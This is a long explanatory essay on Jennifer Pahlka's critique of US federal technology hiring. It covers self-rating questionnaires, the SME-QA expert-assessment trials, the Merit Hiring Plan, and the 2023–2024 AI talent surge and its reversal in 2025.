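# Jennifer Pahlka on Federal Tech Hiring and AI Talent in Government

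## How federal hiring works and why Pahlka says it rejects technical experts

Jennifer Pahlka is an American writer on government reform and a former federal official. She founded Code for America, a non-profit that works on digital public services, and served as US deputy chief technology officer under President Obama in 2013 and 2014. In that role she helped start the US Digital Service, a White House unit that lends engineers and designers to federal agencies, and had to find a way to hire them. She later sat on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and in 2023 she published *Recoding America*, a book about why laws so often fail when agencies carry them out. She argues that many capable technologists want to work for the federal government, but its hiring process rejects them before anyone who understands their work has read their applications.

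That process grew out of a reform against patronage, the practice, common for much of the nineteenth century, of politicians giving federal jobs to their supporters. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace patronage with appointment on merit, and the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 restated that aim in a set of merit system principles, including selection by ability after fair and open competition. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets and enforces the rules. Filling a job through a public announcement under those rules is usually called competitive hiring. Each job belongs to an occupational series, such as 2210 for information technology, and most white-collar jobs have a General Schedule (GS) grade. The grade determines the pay, and OPM ties each grade to set amounts of education or experience. Eligible veterans who qualify for a job also have a legal advantage over other applicants,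 called veterans' preference.

### From announcement to certificate

Before a federal agency announces a job for a software developer, the hiring manager gets approval for the post and works with human resources staff to describe the job and the skills it needs. They also choose how to assess applicants. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a research team inside the federal government, says this choice depends on the job's requirements, the likely number of applicants and the urgency of the vacancy.

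In *Culture eats policy*, Pahlka (2023) describes how applicants are then screened. Human resources staff send every developer who applies a questionnaire asking them to rate their own skill at each task in the job description. Anyone who doesn't return it is eliminated. Staff then take the highest scorers, in effect the people who know to rate themselves as masters of every task, and check their resumes for words that match the announcement. These staff are generalists trained in hiring rules and usually not in software. In *Beyond the checkbox*, a study from the Niskanen Center, the think tank where Pahlka is a senior fellow, Madison and Menchaca (2025) also complain that self-ratings do little to distinguish candidates.

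A private-sector resume of one or two pages put the developer at a disadvantage, because applicants who knew the system sent six pages or more and included the expected keywords. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* now include a two-page limit, dated September 2025. The limit may not help the developer much. *From the trenches*, an article from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, warns that short resumes make technical and senior experience harder to recognise, and that applicants use AI to fill them with keywords.

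Staff label the remaining candidates "minimally qualified" and apply veterans' preference to them. Under section 3309 of Title 5 of the US Code, a veteran who passes an examination receives points on top of the rating earned. The hiring manager then receives a certificate, or "cert", which lists the eligible candidates. The manager chooses someone from the list or rejects the whole list and starts again.

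Pahlka calls veterans' preference admirable but objects to how agencies apply it. The law gives preference to veterans who have passed an "examination", and agencies count a self-rating and a keyword check as one. She considers this practice "arguably illegal" and thinks it also harms veterans, because managers who keep receiving lists of unqualified veterans come to assume that no veteran on a list can do the job.

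Pahlka (2024) also complains of hiring delays. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, her testimony to a Senate committee, she spoke of technology leaders stuck for nine months or longer. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Describing candidate assessments and hiring outcomes*, which covers five bureaus of the Interior Department, gives shorter intervals for part of the process. With self-assessment, an average of about 12 days passed between the closing of an announcement and the cert (the list of candidates sent to the hiring manager), and another 37 before a selection. Most of the measured wait came after the manager received the list. These averages do not refute her totals, because they leave out the time needed to get a job approved and announced.

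### How often announcements fail

The figures Pahlka uses most come from a dashboard that OPM, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the White House budget office released in January 2021. According to the accompanying report, as quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, 90 percent of competitive job announcements open to the public relied solely on a self-assessment questionnaire and a resume review by human resources staff. Of these announcements, 53 percent led to a job offer, and the remaining 47 percent are the source of Pahlka's "half".

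Pahlka has applied the claim that about half of federal hiring attempts fail to two different groups. In *Addressing flaws in the government's process for hiring technologists*, an opinion article published in The Hill in early 2021, she applied it only to postings that relied solely on applicants' self-assessments. *The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2024) does the same, reporting that 51 percent of such postings lead to an offer. In *Culture eats policy*, however, she writes that "almost half" of all public announcements end without a hire, and she told the Senate that "half of all hiring actions fail".

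The wording barely affects the number. Nextgov's *Dashboard Offers Data on Agency Hiring Processes and Lack of Objective Assessments* (2021) reported from the same release that announcements with at least one additional assessment, such as an online reasoning test, also led to a selection 53 percent of the time. If both groups have the same success rate, the overall rate is the same too, and the Partnership for Public Service (2021) accordingly said that roughly half of all competitive public announcements in fiscal year 2020 failed to produce a selection.

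That second 53 percent, though, doesn't fit her explanation well. Pahlka told senators that hiring actions fail because managers receive lists with no qualified candidates, and she blames self-rating for those lists. If that is right, agencies that added a test should have filled more of their vacancies, but on average they did not. At the Interior Department, 72 percent of hiring actions that used self-assessment ended in a selection, against 67 percent of those that used USA Hire, OPM's set of online tests. Federal News Network's *Agencies struggle to find qualified talent through public job postings* called the record of the other methods a mixed bag.

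These comparisons are not experiments, so other factors could explain the differences. Agencies may reserve tests for the jobs that are hardest to fill, and a vacancy can lapse because the money ran out or the favoured candidate went elsewhere. The selection rate is also a poor measure of quality, since it counts a hire as a success even if the manager settled for the best of a weak list. Pahlka's account of how agencies screen applicants is well supported, but the dashboard's comparison does not support her claim that this screening is why half of announcements fail.

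Agencies kept relying on self-rating despite several orders to end it. A presidential order required additional assessments in June 2020, and Congress made the requirement law in the *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* (2024). Yet OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* (2025) found that in fiscal year 2025, 91.23 percent of announcements open to the public at 23 large agencies still used self-report questionnaires alone. Those 41,386 announcements led to 44,156 selections, a little over one each, while the 3,977 announcements with other assessments led to 3,604, a little under one each. Because one announcement can fill several jobs, these counts do not show how many announcements ended with nobody hired.

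OPM has since moved to end the questionnaire. It first told agencies to stop using self-ratings to rank candidates by the end of September 2025, then expected the change in early 2026. That February, OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026) still directed agencies to phase out the practice. OPM declared the practice over in *Trust but verify*. However, the tests it extended across government on 25 March 2026 measure general abilities, and in July it was still planning the wider move to tests of technical skill in its *Governmentwide Implementation Plan for Transition to Technical Assessments* (2026), so an agency can drop the questionnaire and still have nobody in the early rounds who knows the work.

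### Three attempts to hire

Selection rates don't show whether the people on a rejected list were unqualified, so Pahlka turns to individual cases. She watched the first from the same White House office in 2014, when Marina Nitze, chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs, tried to hire a web designer. Nitze had no staff and had built two websites for the department herself. The government had no job classification for web designers, so she and the department's human resources team adapted an existing IT posting. Colleagues with contacts in the technology industry urged good designers to apply, and many did. The first cert arrived a few months later with no designers on it, not even beginners.

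Yadira Sanchez, who led a technology team at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, had the same problem when hiring a product manager, the person who decides what software should do. Some of her applicants were already doing well on the project as contractors, and she had reminded applicants to get help writing a government-style resume. None of the strong candidates reached the cert. The top-ranked candidate had pasted the bullet points from the announcement into a resume, in the same font and with no other words around them. Human resources staff insisted that this was the most qualified person under their process.

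Both stories come only from the hiring side, as told by Pahlka. People who took part in the third, about Jack Cable, had already published an account of it. The Defense Digital Service, a technology team in the Pentagon, ran contests called Hack the Pentagon in which outsiders searched for security flaws in military systems. Cable, at 17, beat about 600 others. *Fighting the Hiring Process Instead of Our Adversaries* (Brady, Carter and Ellsworth, 2019) gives the team's side of what followed, without naming him. He had reported 30 vulnerabilities and was interested in an internship. The team spent the next eight months and about 200 staff hours trying to bring him in, and went to three personnel organisations looking for a legal route and a specialist willing to use it.

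Human resources staff twice rejected his resume as too weak for the grade at which the team could use direct hire authority, OPM's permission to hire without the usual rating and ranking of candidates. After he lengthened it to five pages, a classifier, the specialist who matches experience to grades, put him at GS-4, which paid less than $16 an hour. His resume named programming tools such as Node.js and MongoDB, while the standard required a wide range of knowledge of "computer requirements and techniques". The team wrote a memo showing where the two matched, but the human resources office rejected it. Senior Pentagon leaders ordered the hire only when a private employer was about to take him. The office then hired him on his original one-page resume, at a reasonable but still below-market rate. He started in the summer of 2018.

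Pahlka's later versions of the story keep the outline but change its most quotable detail. OPM's standard for GS-5 accepted experience as a "computer sales representative", and Brady and colleagues liked to point out that Cable would have qualified after a year at Best Buy, the electronics chain. In her 2021 article Pahlka credited that remark to the team, although she ended by saying that the country should not tell technical talent to go and sell "TVs and laptops for a year". In *Culture eats policy*, the remark became advice from a human resources professional, who told Cable to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and come back. Pahlka (2024), an essay on AI and bureaucracy, repeats this. She may have had another source, perhaps someone who was in the conversation. But the 2019 version is safer to repeat, because the team wrote its account within a year of the hire and did not mention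 any such advice, and Pahlka herself contributed to the Defense Innovation Board study that printed the account.

Her 2024 essay also presents the case as typical of competitive hiring, but it fits that description only loosely. The team was looking for internships and direct hire authority, and in its account neither the questionnaire nor veterans' preference played any part. The obstacles for Cable were the grade standards and the people who assessed his resume against them.

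### Fear of blame and the cascade of rigidity

To explain why human resources staff defend a process that gives managers unusable lists, Pahlka starts with two kinds of accountability. When a programme fails, politicians summon officials to hearings about the results. The agency itself, its inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, check whether the same officials followed procedure. The hearings are unpleasant, but legislators cannot fire a civil servant or block a promotion. An official who breaches procedure, or is merely thought to have done so, can lose their job or their chance of promotion. A careful official therefore follows procedure even when it produces a bad result.

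Federal hiring staff may have hundreds or thousands of applications for one job and must give each the same scrutiny. Using as little judgment as possible is the fastest way to do that and the easiest to defend. A clerk can match phrases without making the kind of judgment that somebody could challenge, such as a programmer's preference for one applicant's experience over another's. Pahlka says agencies kept experts out of the early rounds for so long that many officials now believe expert review is illegal. The merit principles don't ban it, and OPM guidance quoted by Brady and colleagues calls the use of experts from outside human resources "entirely appropriate (and encouraged!)". OPM and the US Digital Service have built a process around expert review, the subject-matter-expert qualification assessment (SME-QA).

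Pahlka calls the general pattern the "cascade of rigidity". As she and Greenway describe it, lawmakers state a broad principle, and each level of the hierarchy below translates it into narrower instructions that leave less room for discretion. In hiring, the principle is that agencies should choose on merit, without favouritism. Further down, this becomes a duty to keep bias out of the review of applications, then a custom that only staff trained in the rules may conduct the review, and finally a search for identical wording. This can happen without anyone being lazy or hostile, because loosening a step requires everyone with a say to accept a risk, while a single objection is enough to keep the stricter reading. Pahlka finds it ironic that rules against patronage now favour applicants with a friend inside government who can coach them through the first screen.

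Pahlka's fullest example of this process concerns software for GPS satellites. She traces one unnecessary component from an illustration in a White House-level document, through Defense Department and Air Force policies, to a contract that required it. For hiring, she identifies the law at the top and the practice at the bottom but names no comparable series of memos in between. The refusal of the team's memo in the Cable case directly shows one step, in one department. The end of that case is stronger evidence because fear of blame explains it well. The same one-page resume failed under ordinary handling but succeeded once senior leaders had taken responsibility for the decision, with no change in law or regulation.

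Caution in human resources offices explains only part of the problem. Nitze's difficulties began with a classification system that had no place for a web designer, and the GS-5 standard that Cable failed to meet was written OPM policy, which a bolder office would also have faced. Pahlka recognised this in 2021, when she asked Congress to let agencies waive OPM's qualification rules for a limited number of jobs. The Partnership for Public Service gives such structural causes more weight than Pahlka does. It argues that Congress has not meaningfully updated the laws on hiring, pay and classification since the 1970s, that OPM and the agencies added complicated rules to those laws, and that myths and risk aversion then grew while human resources offices lacked money and staff. Its January 2024 *Statement for the Record COA Hearing on AI Ready Workforce* urged Congress to strengthen those offices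 before expecting them to handle a wave of AI hiring.

Good evidence supports the staffing half of this argument. Only 15 percent of the 117 agencies in OPM's 2025 data employed industrial-organisational psychologists, the specialists who design and validate job tests, to work on assessments. At the Interior Department, manual assessments took 27 days to yield a cert, against 12 for self-assessment. An understaffed office therefore has enough reason to choose the questionnaire even if fear plays no part. Pahlka lists the requirement for psychologists to review many routine actions among the system's "crippling bottlenecks", whereas OPM wants agencies to employ more psychologists.

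The two diagnoses have moved closer together. In 2023 Pahlka wrote that lawmakers, in these cases at least, "did their part", and blamed how agencies carried out the law. Her report with Greenway a year later calls for changes to statute and regulation as well as to practice and culture. The Partnership says the main barriers to testing applicants' skills are no longer statutory since the Chance to Compete Act, though it still wants Congress to reform veterans' preference and the pay and classification system.

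OPM has begun revising the written standards. In April 2026 it announced a new one for the 2210 series. According to MeriTalk, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wrote that applicants would qualify through a formal assessment instead of a bachelor's degree or a minimum period of work, and that applicants for software jobs would have to pass coding tests. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Elevates Tech Over Reading Skills For New Hires* reports that Kupor gave the example of Edward Coristine, a 19-year-old developer who had dropped out of college and whose lack of credentials had counted against him, much as Cable's had. Other occupations will wait longer. OPM had planned to update more than 300 series by the end of September 2026, and on 30 November Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reported the start of a review that will eventually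 cover more than 600. New standards would remove the rule that held Cable at GS-4, but they will not by themselves give human resources offices more staff or more confidence in letting programmers assess other programmers.

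## How subject-matter experts can assess applicants, and what the trials found

The subject-matter-expert qualification assessment (SME-QA) lets programmers judge other programmers under the existing rules for competitive hiring. The US Digital Service and OPM began testing it in January 2019. In a 2024 interview with the newsletter Statecraft, Pahlka cited SME-QA as evidence that agencies can hire skilled people quickly and fairly "with the existing law and policy that we have".

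### How the process works

Before the agency announces a job, people who already do that kind of work spend two days with human resources specialists and an industrial-organisational psychologist, listing what a new hire must be able to do from the first day. This list replaces the general job description that staff would otherwise turn into a self-assessment questionnaire. According to Madison and Menchaca, OPM has endorsed the method, so an agency that follows it can treat its assessment as valid under equal employment rules.

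When applications arrive, the experts compare each resume with the list, a review otherwise done by a human resources generalist searching for matching words. A programmer doing this review would have known what the tools on Jack Cable's resume were. Applicants who pass then have a structured interview, held by phone in the first trials, which replaces their rating of their own skill. The experts record which abilities each rejected applicant lacked. Human resources staff check that record but defer to the experts on whether the person can do the work.

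Only applicants who pass both stages count as qualified. Human resources staff then apply veterans' preference and issue the certificate as usual. This order addresses Pahlka's complaint that agencies treat a self-rating as an examination, because veterans receive preference after showing an expert in the field that they can do the job.

### The 2019 trials

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Interior Department's National Park Service each used the process to hire IT specialists at GS-13. The U.S. Digital Service's *Changing how the government hires technical talent* reports that the experts found 11 percent of applicants qualified at Interior and 22 percent at HHS. Managers selected 13 people at Interior and 7 at HHS. In the earlier hiring rounds used for comparison, more applicants qualified but managers selected fewer of them, and none at Interior.

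One HHS manager described getting a list of 36 people "who can do the job". If that was the whole list, about 160 people had applied, and the department chose roughly one in five of those who qualified.

The U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots* also reports that managers made their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the certificate, compared with an average of 37 days across government. The comparison probably overstates the gain, since a manager filling a dozen jobs from one certificate makes the first choice well before the last. It also leaves out the weeks that experts spent on reviews and interviews before the certificate was issued. An Interior manager gave a more telling comparison for the whole process, saying the office was used to hiring taking a year and this round took two months.

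The trials cannot show how much of the improvement came from the experts. They ran at only two agencies, did not randomly assign announcements to the old or new process, and compared results with past rounds that may have differed in pay, publicity or number of vacancies. Both agencies also had help from a White House team that wanted the trial to succeed. Managers may have been more willing to choose from a list because their colleagues had spent weeks producing it. The Digital Service judged a list's quality mainly by how many selections managers made from it, and these accounts do not report how the new employees performed.

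Even so, the results fit Pahlka's explanation better than the 2021 dashboard does, which showed that adding an assessment made no difference to the selection rate. In The Hill, Pahlka wrote that every posting in the SME-QA pilots had produced a hire. Expert review may work where a general test does not, although there were few pilots and their managers were unusually committed.

OPM's director told agencies in September 2019 that they could use the method, and agencies later tried it for other kinds of work. In 2020 nine departments shared a job announcement for customer experience specialists, who improve the way the public uses government services. Of the 124 applicants who passed the resume review, 44 passed two rounds of interviews, and managers had their certificates six weeks after the posting. They made 22 offers, and applicants had accepted 17 by the time the government published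 the results. The State Department has since used SME-QA outside technology, for grants managers and foreign affairs officers.

### What a round costs

In the 2019 trials, eight experts spent an average of 57.5 hours each on a round and two human resources specialists spent 115 hours each, for a total of 690 hours. The Digital Service put the cost at $6,692 per hire if a round produced five hires, which implies a total of about $33,460. It got lower per-hire figures for larger numbers of hires by dividing the same total among them.

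| Hires from one round | Cost per hire |
|---|---|
| 1 | $33,460 |
| 3 | $11,153 |
| 4 | $8,365 |
| 6 | $5,577 |
| 7 | $4,780 |
| 8 | $4,183 |
| 13 | $2,574 |

The Digital Service compared these costs with an industry average of $4,425, from the Society for Human Resource Management, and a federal benchmark of $10,561 for hires from outside government. It said six selections would match the industry average, but by its own figures a round needs eight. Four are enough to beat the federal benchmark. Using this averaged cost, Interior's 13 selections each cost less than either benchmark, while the seven at HHS each cost slightly more than the industry average. The estimate counts only staff time, so the benchmarks may include expenses it leaves out, such as advertising. It also treats every selection as a hire, although some people decline offers.

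Madison and Menchaca found that managers saw the method's value for filling many similar jobs at once but were less willing to use experts' time to fill one or two, which helps to explain why it has spread slowly. Pahlka blamed senior officials, telling Statecraft that they had not made SME-QA a priority or told staff that its results mattered more than the rules in agency hiring manuals. She had also heard complaints that OPM was weakening the process while expanding it.

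Leaders could reduce the work of assessment by having several agencies hire from one assessment, as Pahlka recommends. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* reports that agencies did not trust screening they had not run themselves. OPM's guidance also requires an agency to check that another agency's criteria suit its own job. Some agencies screened the same candidates two or three times, which took more work than hiring separately would have.

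### Pahlka's proposals

Pahlka wants OPM to spread SME-QA to all competitive announcements open to the public, and to help agencies adopt it instead of just issuing guidance. The 23 large agencies in OPM's 2025 count posted about 45,000 such announcements. If each took 690 hours of expert time, the work would occupy about 15,000 people full time. Many jobs would need less effort than a GS-13 IT post, and agencies could combine announcements, but the total shows why Madison and Menchaca think the method cannot meet the broader need.

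Her second proposal would let agencies waive OPM's grade standards, which remain an obstacle under SME-QA, for a limited number of posts. It follows a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. With a waiver, an agency could have offered Cable a reasonable grade without first persuading a job classifier.

The other proposals concern how agencies are overseen. Pahlka says congressional staff ask her which new mandates to impose, and she asks them how the existing ones are working. She wants them to find out which burdens they could remove and what help agencies need. Madison and Menchaca likewise want OPM to focus less on monitoring compliance and more on supporting agencies, including through a marketplace of tests that agencies can share. They also want hiring managers to play a larger part in screening.

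Pahlka is wary of letting AI screen applicants. She told Statecraft that people who welcome AI because it can select candidates are "doubling down on the dysfunction of not wanting to be responsible". She objects to software that gives officials another way to avoid a decision, so her objection would not rule out a tool that helps an expert who still has to make and defend the choice.

### What the government adopted

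Axios' *White House rolling out new "merit-based" federal hiring plans* (2025) notes that the Chance to Compete Act passed the Senate in late 2024 with no opposition. OPM's summary of the law mentions a greater role for subject-matter experts. But Madison and Menchaca point out that the Act does nothing to make assessments quicker or cheaper to develop. They cite reports of new tests taking as long as 18 months and costing $250,000, and say the cost can exceed $500,000.

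A conventional test therefore costs far more to create than an SME-QA round does to run. But an agency can then give the test to thousands of applicants at little extra cost, while experts must read every additional resume. The federal government gets more than 22 million applications a year for at most 300,000 jobs, so OPM has good reason to prefer tests that people don't have to grade.

OPM and the White House put the Act into practice with the Merit Hiring Plan, issued on 29 May 2025. The plan directed agencies to use technical or other objective assessments and to share lists of candidates. According to OPM, it also aimed to bring the average time to hire below 80 days and to standardise job descriptions in 135 occupational series. In a joint analysis, *Breaking Down the New Memos on Federal Hiring*, the Federation of American Scientists and the Niskanen Center welcomed most of the plan,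 saying it pushed these reforms further than any previous administration had. They also warned that it came with no money and that a budget proposal would cut OPM's staff by more than a quarter.

That verdict comes from the two organisations, not from Pahlka, who is a senior fellow at both. Her newsletter, *Eating Policy*, covered the administration's wider efforts the same summer. In it, she and Menchaca stressed different problems. She wrote that sustainable change comes from changing rules and procedures, "not just ignoring them", and he wrote that the government could pursue efficiency or a culture war but not both at once.

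The standard tests that OPM extended in March 2026 cover more than 400 federal roles, and applicants can reuse their results when they apply elsewhere. This removes much of the repeated effort that Pahlka dislikes. But the tests do not include the expert review that defines SME-QA. Tech Force, OPM's recruitment programme for technologists, comes closer to SME-QA by adding a commercial test of coding and data science.

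Federal policy presumes that an AI tool is "high impact" if it serves as a principal basis for an employment decision. Such tools need testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM, in a memo to agency heads on 27 August 2026, took the view that tools for evaluating applicants usually fall outside this category. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision.

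That condition formally meets Pahlka's demand that a person answer for the choice, but a human resources specialist with a thousand applications has the same reasons to accept an AI recommendation as to accept a keyword match. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job without being covered by the safeguards. The memo therefore relies on human judgment while dropping safeguards that would help show whether officials were really reviewing the results.

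### Discretion and patronage

Giving officials more room for judgment also gives them more room for favouritism, which the merit rules exist to prevent. The Merit Hiring Plan is an example of this danger. It required applicants for jobs at GS-5 and above to write four short essays. In one, they had to pick one or two of the president's executive orders or policy initiatives that mattered to them and describe how they would help carry these out. Agency leaders, or people they chose, also had to approve each selection and hold a final interview to confirm "organizational fit and commitment to American ideals".

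Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, calls the question a loyalty test in *The Politicization of Federal Hiring*. He recalls that Justice Department appointees under George W. Bush caused a scandal by searching applicants' resumes for signs of their politics, and writes that the government now asks applicants directly. But he also praises SME-QA for letting federal engineers assess technical skill. He accepts more discretion in hiring as long as political appointees stay out of individual decisions.

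SME-QA has some protection against favouritism. The experts set their criteria before they see any applications and must give reasons that human resources staff can check. In the 2020 round, two experts read every resume independently, and a third settled disagreements. An interview about commitment to American ideals has no comparable standard. But SME-QA controls only who reaches the certificate, so an appointee with the final say could still pick the most loyal person from a list of people who can all do the job.

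OPM soon softened the requirement. In a June 2025 email, it told agencies not to score the essays, not to reject applicants who skipped them and not to use them as an "ideological litmus test", according to Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes ‘favorite EO’ essay following legal challenge* (2025). Hiring managers and agency leaders could still read the answers. Three federal employee unions sued that November, arguing that the question compels political speech and lets officials discriminate by viewpoint, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*.

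On 11 September 2026, George O'Toole, a federal judge in Boston, blocked agencies from asking job applicants the "favorite executive order" question. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* that O'Toole found he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had.

Job protection matters here too, because employees without it have more to fear from an appointee. Schedule F was a plan from President Trump's first term to remove that protection from many civil servants. Before the 2024 election, Pahlka called it "dangerous" and compared it to setting off a nuclear bomb. She also called the status quo "intolerable" and said that agencies should be able to dismiss people more easily, a subject she thinks the left avoids. She wanted leaders to offer voters a moderate alternative to Schedule F that combined easier dismissal with better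 assessment, support and training.

The administration went ahead with a successor, Schedule Policy/Career. OPM's final rule of February 2026 lets the administration remove job protections and appeal rights from employees it considers to influence policy (Piper, 2026, *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce*). National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) puts the number of these employees at about 50,000. Agencies have since begun advertising jobs in the new category, according to Government Executive's *Hiring*, so some recruits will start without the protections that Pahlka said were important.

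Pahlka generally responds to calls for tighter control by arguing that more control makes weak agencies weaker. Critics tell her that many government technology teams are not good enough to trust and need constraints. She replies that if the teams lack skill or judgment, the government should build those up, because constraints only lead to more constraints. That is a reasonable answer to a worry about incompetence, but it does not address a capable official who uses discretion to hire allies. To guard against such hiring, her case depends on the protections she wanted to keep when she opposed Schedule F.

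Some evidence from the states counts against the prediction that loosening civil service rules would bring back nineteenth-century patronage. An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to fix government HR* cites Texas, Florida and Arizona as states that perform well, and says that in surveys, state employees and managers can almost never recall politics influencing a hiring or firing decision. But the surveys cover people who work for the state, so they would not include applicants whom an appointee quietly passed over.

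## The AI talent surge of 2023–2024 and what became of it

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered AI policy as a whole and began a recruitment drive called the National AI Talent Surge. The surge aimed to hire AI specialists faster than competitive hiring normally allows. It mostly bypassed the ordinary process that Pahlka wanted repaired, by giving agencies exceptions for AI jobs.

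### What the order set up

Under the order, senior White House officials convened the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, with members from OPM, the General Services Administration and several councils of agency officials. *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), the task force's report to the president, gives the surge three aims: recruits would help agencies use AI in their own services, write and enforce rules for AI, and support AI research. The task force also set up a single web page where specialists could find federal AI jobs.

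OPM gave agencies direct hire authority for AI jobs in six occupations: IT specialist, computer scientist, computer engineer, data scientist, operations researcher, and management and program analyst. It also let them make temporary appointments of up to four years outside the competitive system and change the qualifications for those jobs.

The task force wanted to hire both model builders and people in AI-enabling roles, meaning jobs that make good use of AI possible. Its examples of these roles included product managers, privacy lawyers and recruiters to hire the rest. Press reports later called the people hired "AI experts", but the term fits only some of them.

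### What the figures count

In the month after the order, the government's technology recruitment programmes received an average of 288 percent more AI applications than in earlier periods, but hiring moved more slowly. The programmes included the US Digital Service, the Presidential Innovation Fellows (senior technologists on one-year placements) and the US Digital Corps (a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers).

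| Route into government | Rise in AI applications | AI and AI-enabling hires by 31 March 2024 | Hires planned, April–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | about 200% | more than 150 | none listed |

Agencies planned over 500 more hires by the end of September 2025. The totals come from the agencies' own reports and exclude the Defense Department, which planned to hire more than 2,500 people by fiscal year 2024 and more than 9,000 by 2025.

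By October 2024 the White House had reported 250 hires, according to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025). The April plan implied about 244 by the end of August, so the surge was roughly on schedule. But that schedule left two-thirds of the hiring to the last 13 months, more than half of which fell under the next president.

The order also built on an existing trend. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) reports that the share of federal technical job listings asking for AI skills grew from zero in 2016 to about 9 percent, or 318 roles, in 2024. Only about a quarter of all the AI listings dated from 2024 or later.

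### Pahlka's verdict on the surge

Pahlka identified a flaw in the plan before it had produced any results. In her January 2024 Senate testimony, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience*, she said direct hire authority would remove "a bit of the red tape". But it did not allow pooled hiring, in which several agencies recruit from one announcement and one assessment, so agencies would have to run a separate process for each open position. She said pooling had already brought in many excellent data scientists more quickly.

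Agencies used direct hire authority in only about 30 percent of their AI and AI-enabling postings, which fits Pahlka's view that it was of limited help. But the low share may be partly because the authority covered six occupations, which left out many AI-enabling jobs, such as lawyers. The Department of Homeland Security used it to recruit 50 technologists for a new AI Corps, so a large department with many similar posts could benefit without pooling. Agencies that wanted only one or two people probably lost more from the lack of pooling.

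Her judgment was harsher by September, when Pahlka (2024) called the results "middling" in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* and wrote that the surge did not appear to be living up to expectations. That is a little hard on a programme that was close to its own schedule, but it is fair when measured against what agencies said they needed. They told the task force that they required over 350 more people than they planned to hire, and by April only a little more than 15 agencies had hired anyone.

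She put much of the blame on weak demand. Agencies have outsourced so much of their work, she argued, that the people who run them often don't understand their own systems and can't say what they would use AI for. They ask their vendors instead, and end up discussing a new contract rather than a new hire. Her example is California's unemployment agency, where she worked during the pandemic. A colleague told her that none of its 5,000 staff understood how all the IT systems worked together. By then, the agency had spent 11 years trying to buy a replacement.

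One state agency is weak evidence about federal departments, but the surge's records give Pahlka some support. At a government careers event in autumn 2023, 32 federal agencies advertised about 100 technology jobs to 4,500 prospective applicants and made more than 100 hires. Agencies could evidently fill the jobs they offered, but they offered only about three each. The 350 unplanned posts are evidence against her view, because they show that some agencies knew they needed people and may have lacked the money or the approved positions.

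Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, praised OPM for authorising direct hire but complained that it was more than 18 months late in meeting the requirements of the AI in Government Act. In remarks summarised by Stanford Law School, he said the surge could become a "talent blip" without an occupational series for AI work and a forecast of how many people agencies needed. His complaint fits well with Pahlka's, because an agency has to know what it would do with AI before it can forecast its staffing.

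Pahlka rejects the usual explanation, which is low pay. She told senators that technologists were willing to serve and that agencies were losing them to cumbersome processes, "not because of lower pay". She accepts that the government cannot match pay at companies such as OpenAI, which she said was offering signing bonuses of $1 million. But that money goes to people who build models, while agencies mostly need people who can apply existing ones, a far more common skill.

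The task force gave pay more weight, writing that the gap with private employers makes it harder for agencies to compete for technical skills. Frazier cites Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer, who said much higher wages lure experts to private labs. *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, from rebuilding.tech, blames both pay and a hiring process that often takes six to nine months.

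People applied in large numbers for jobs widely known to pay less, which supports Pahlka's argument, but application counts do not measure how good the candidates were or how many refused an offer. Her argument is weaker for the recruits whose job was to make sure that powerful AI models were safe. For that work, agencies are likely to need the same specialists that AI companies pay so much to keep.

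### The dismissals of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not itself end anyone's job, but the new administration quickly pushed out most of the recruits, according to several former officials cited in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, a TIME article from late April (Bennett, 2025). One of them, Angelica Quirarte, had helped hire about 250 people and estimated that about 10 percent, or roughly 25, remained. She had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so she made this estimate from outside government.

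The recruits were unusually easy to dismiss. Many were still on probation in February 2025, as Brookings points out, and the temporary appointments that had helped agencies hire quickly also made people easier to remove. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led for its first four months, fired hundreds of recent technology hires as part of a wider removal of employees on probation or fixed terms.

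DOGE also took over the US Digital Service, which became the US DOGE Service, and the administration closed 18F, a team at GSA that built software for other agencies. Frazier described plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 April, while these losses continued, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit people with experience designing and deploying AI systems.

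Scott Kupor, OPM's director, disputes the connection. In FedScoop's *Trump's Tech Force treads familiar ground for former government tech leaders*, he said that fewer than 7,000 people had lost their jobs in the probationary firings and that the shortage of modern software skills predated the cuts. He doubted that any organisation would have dismissed AI talent it wanted to keep, but he had no data on recent technology hires. The former officials' account is stronger because they had at least worked with the people concerned, even if the 10 percent figure is only approximate.

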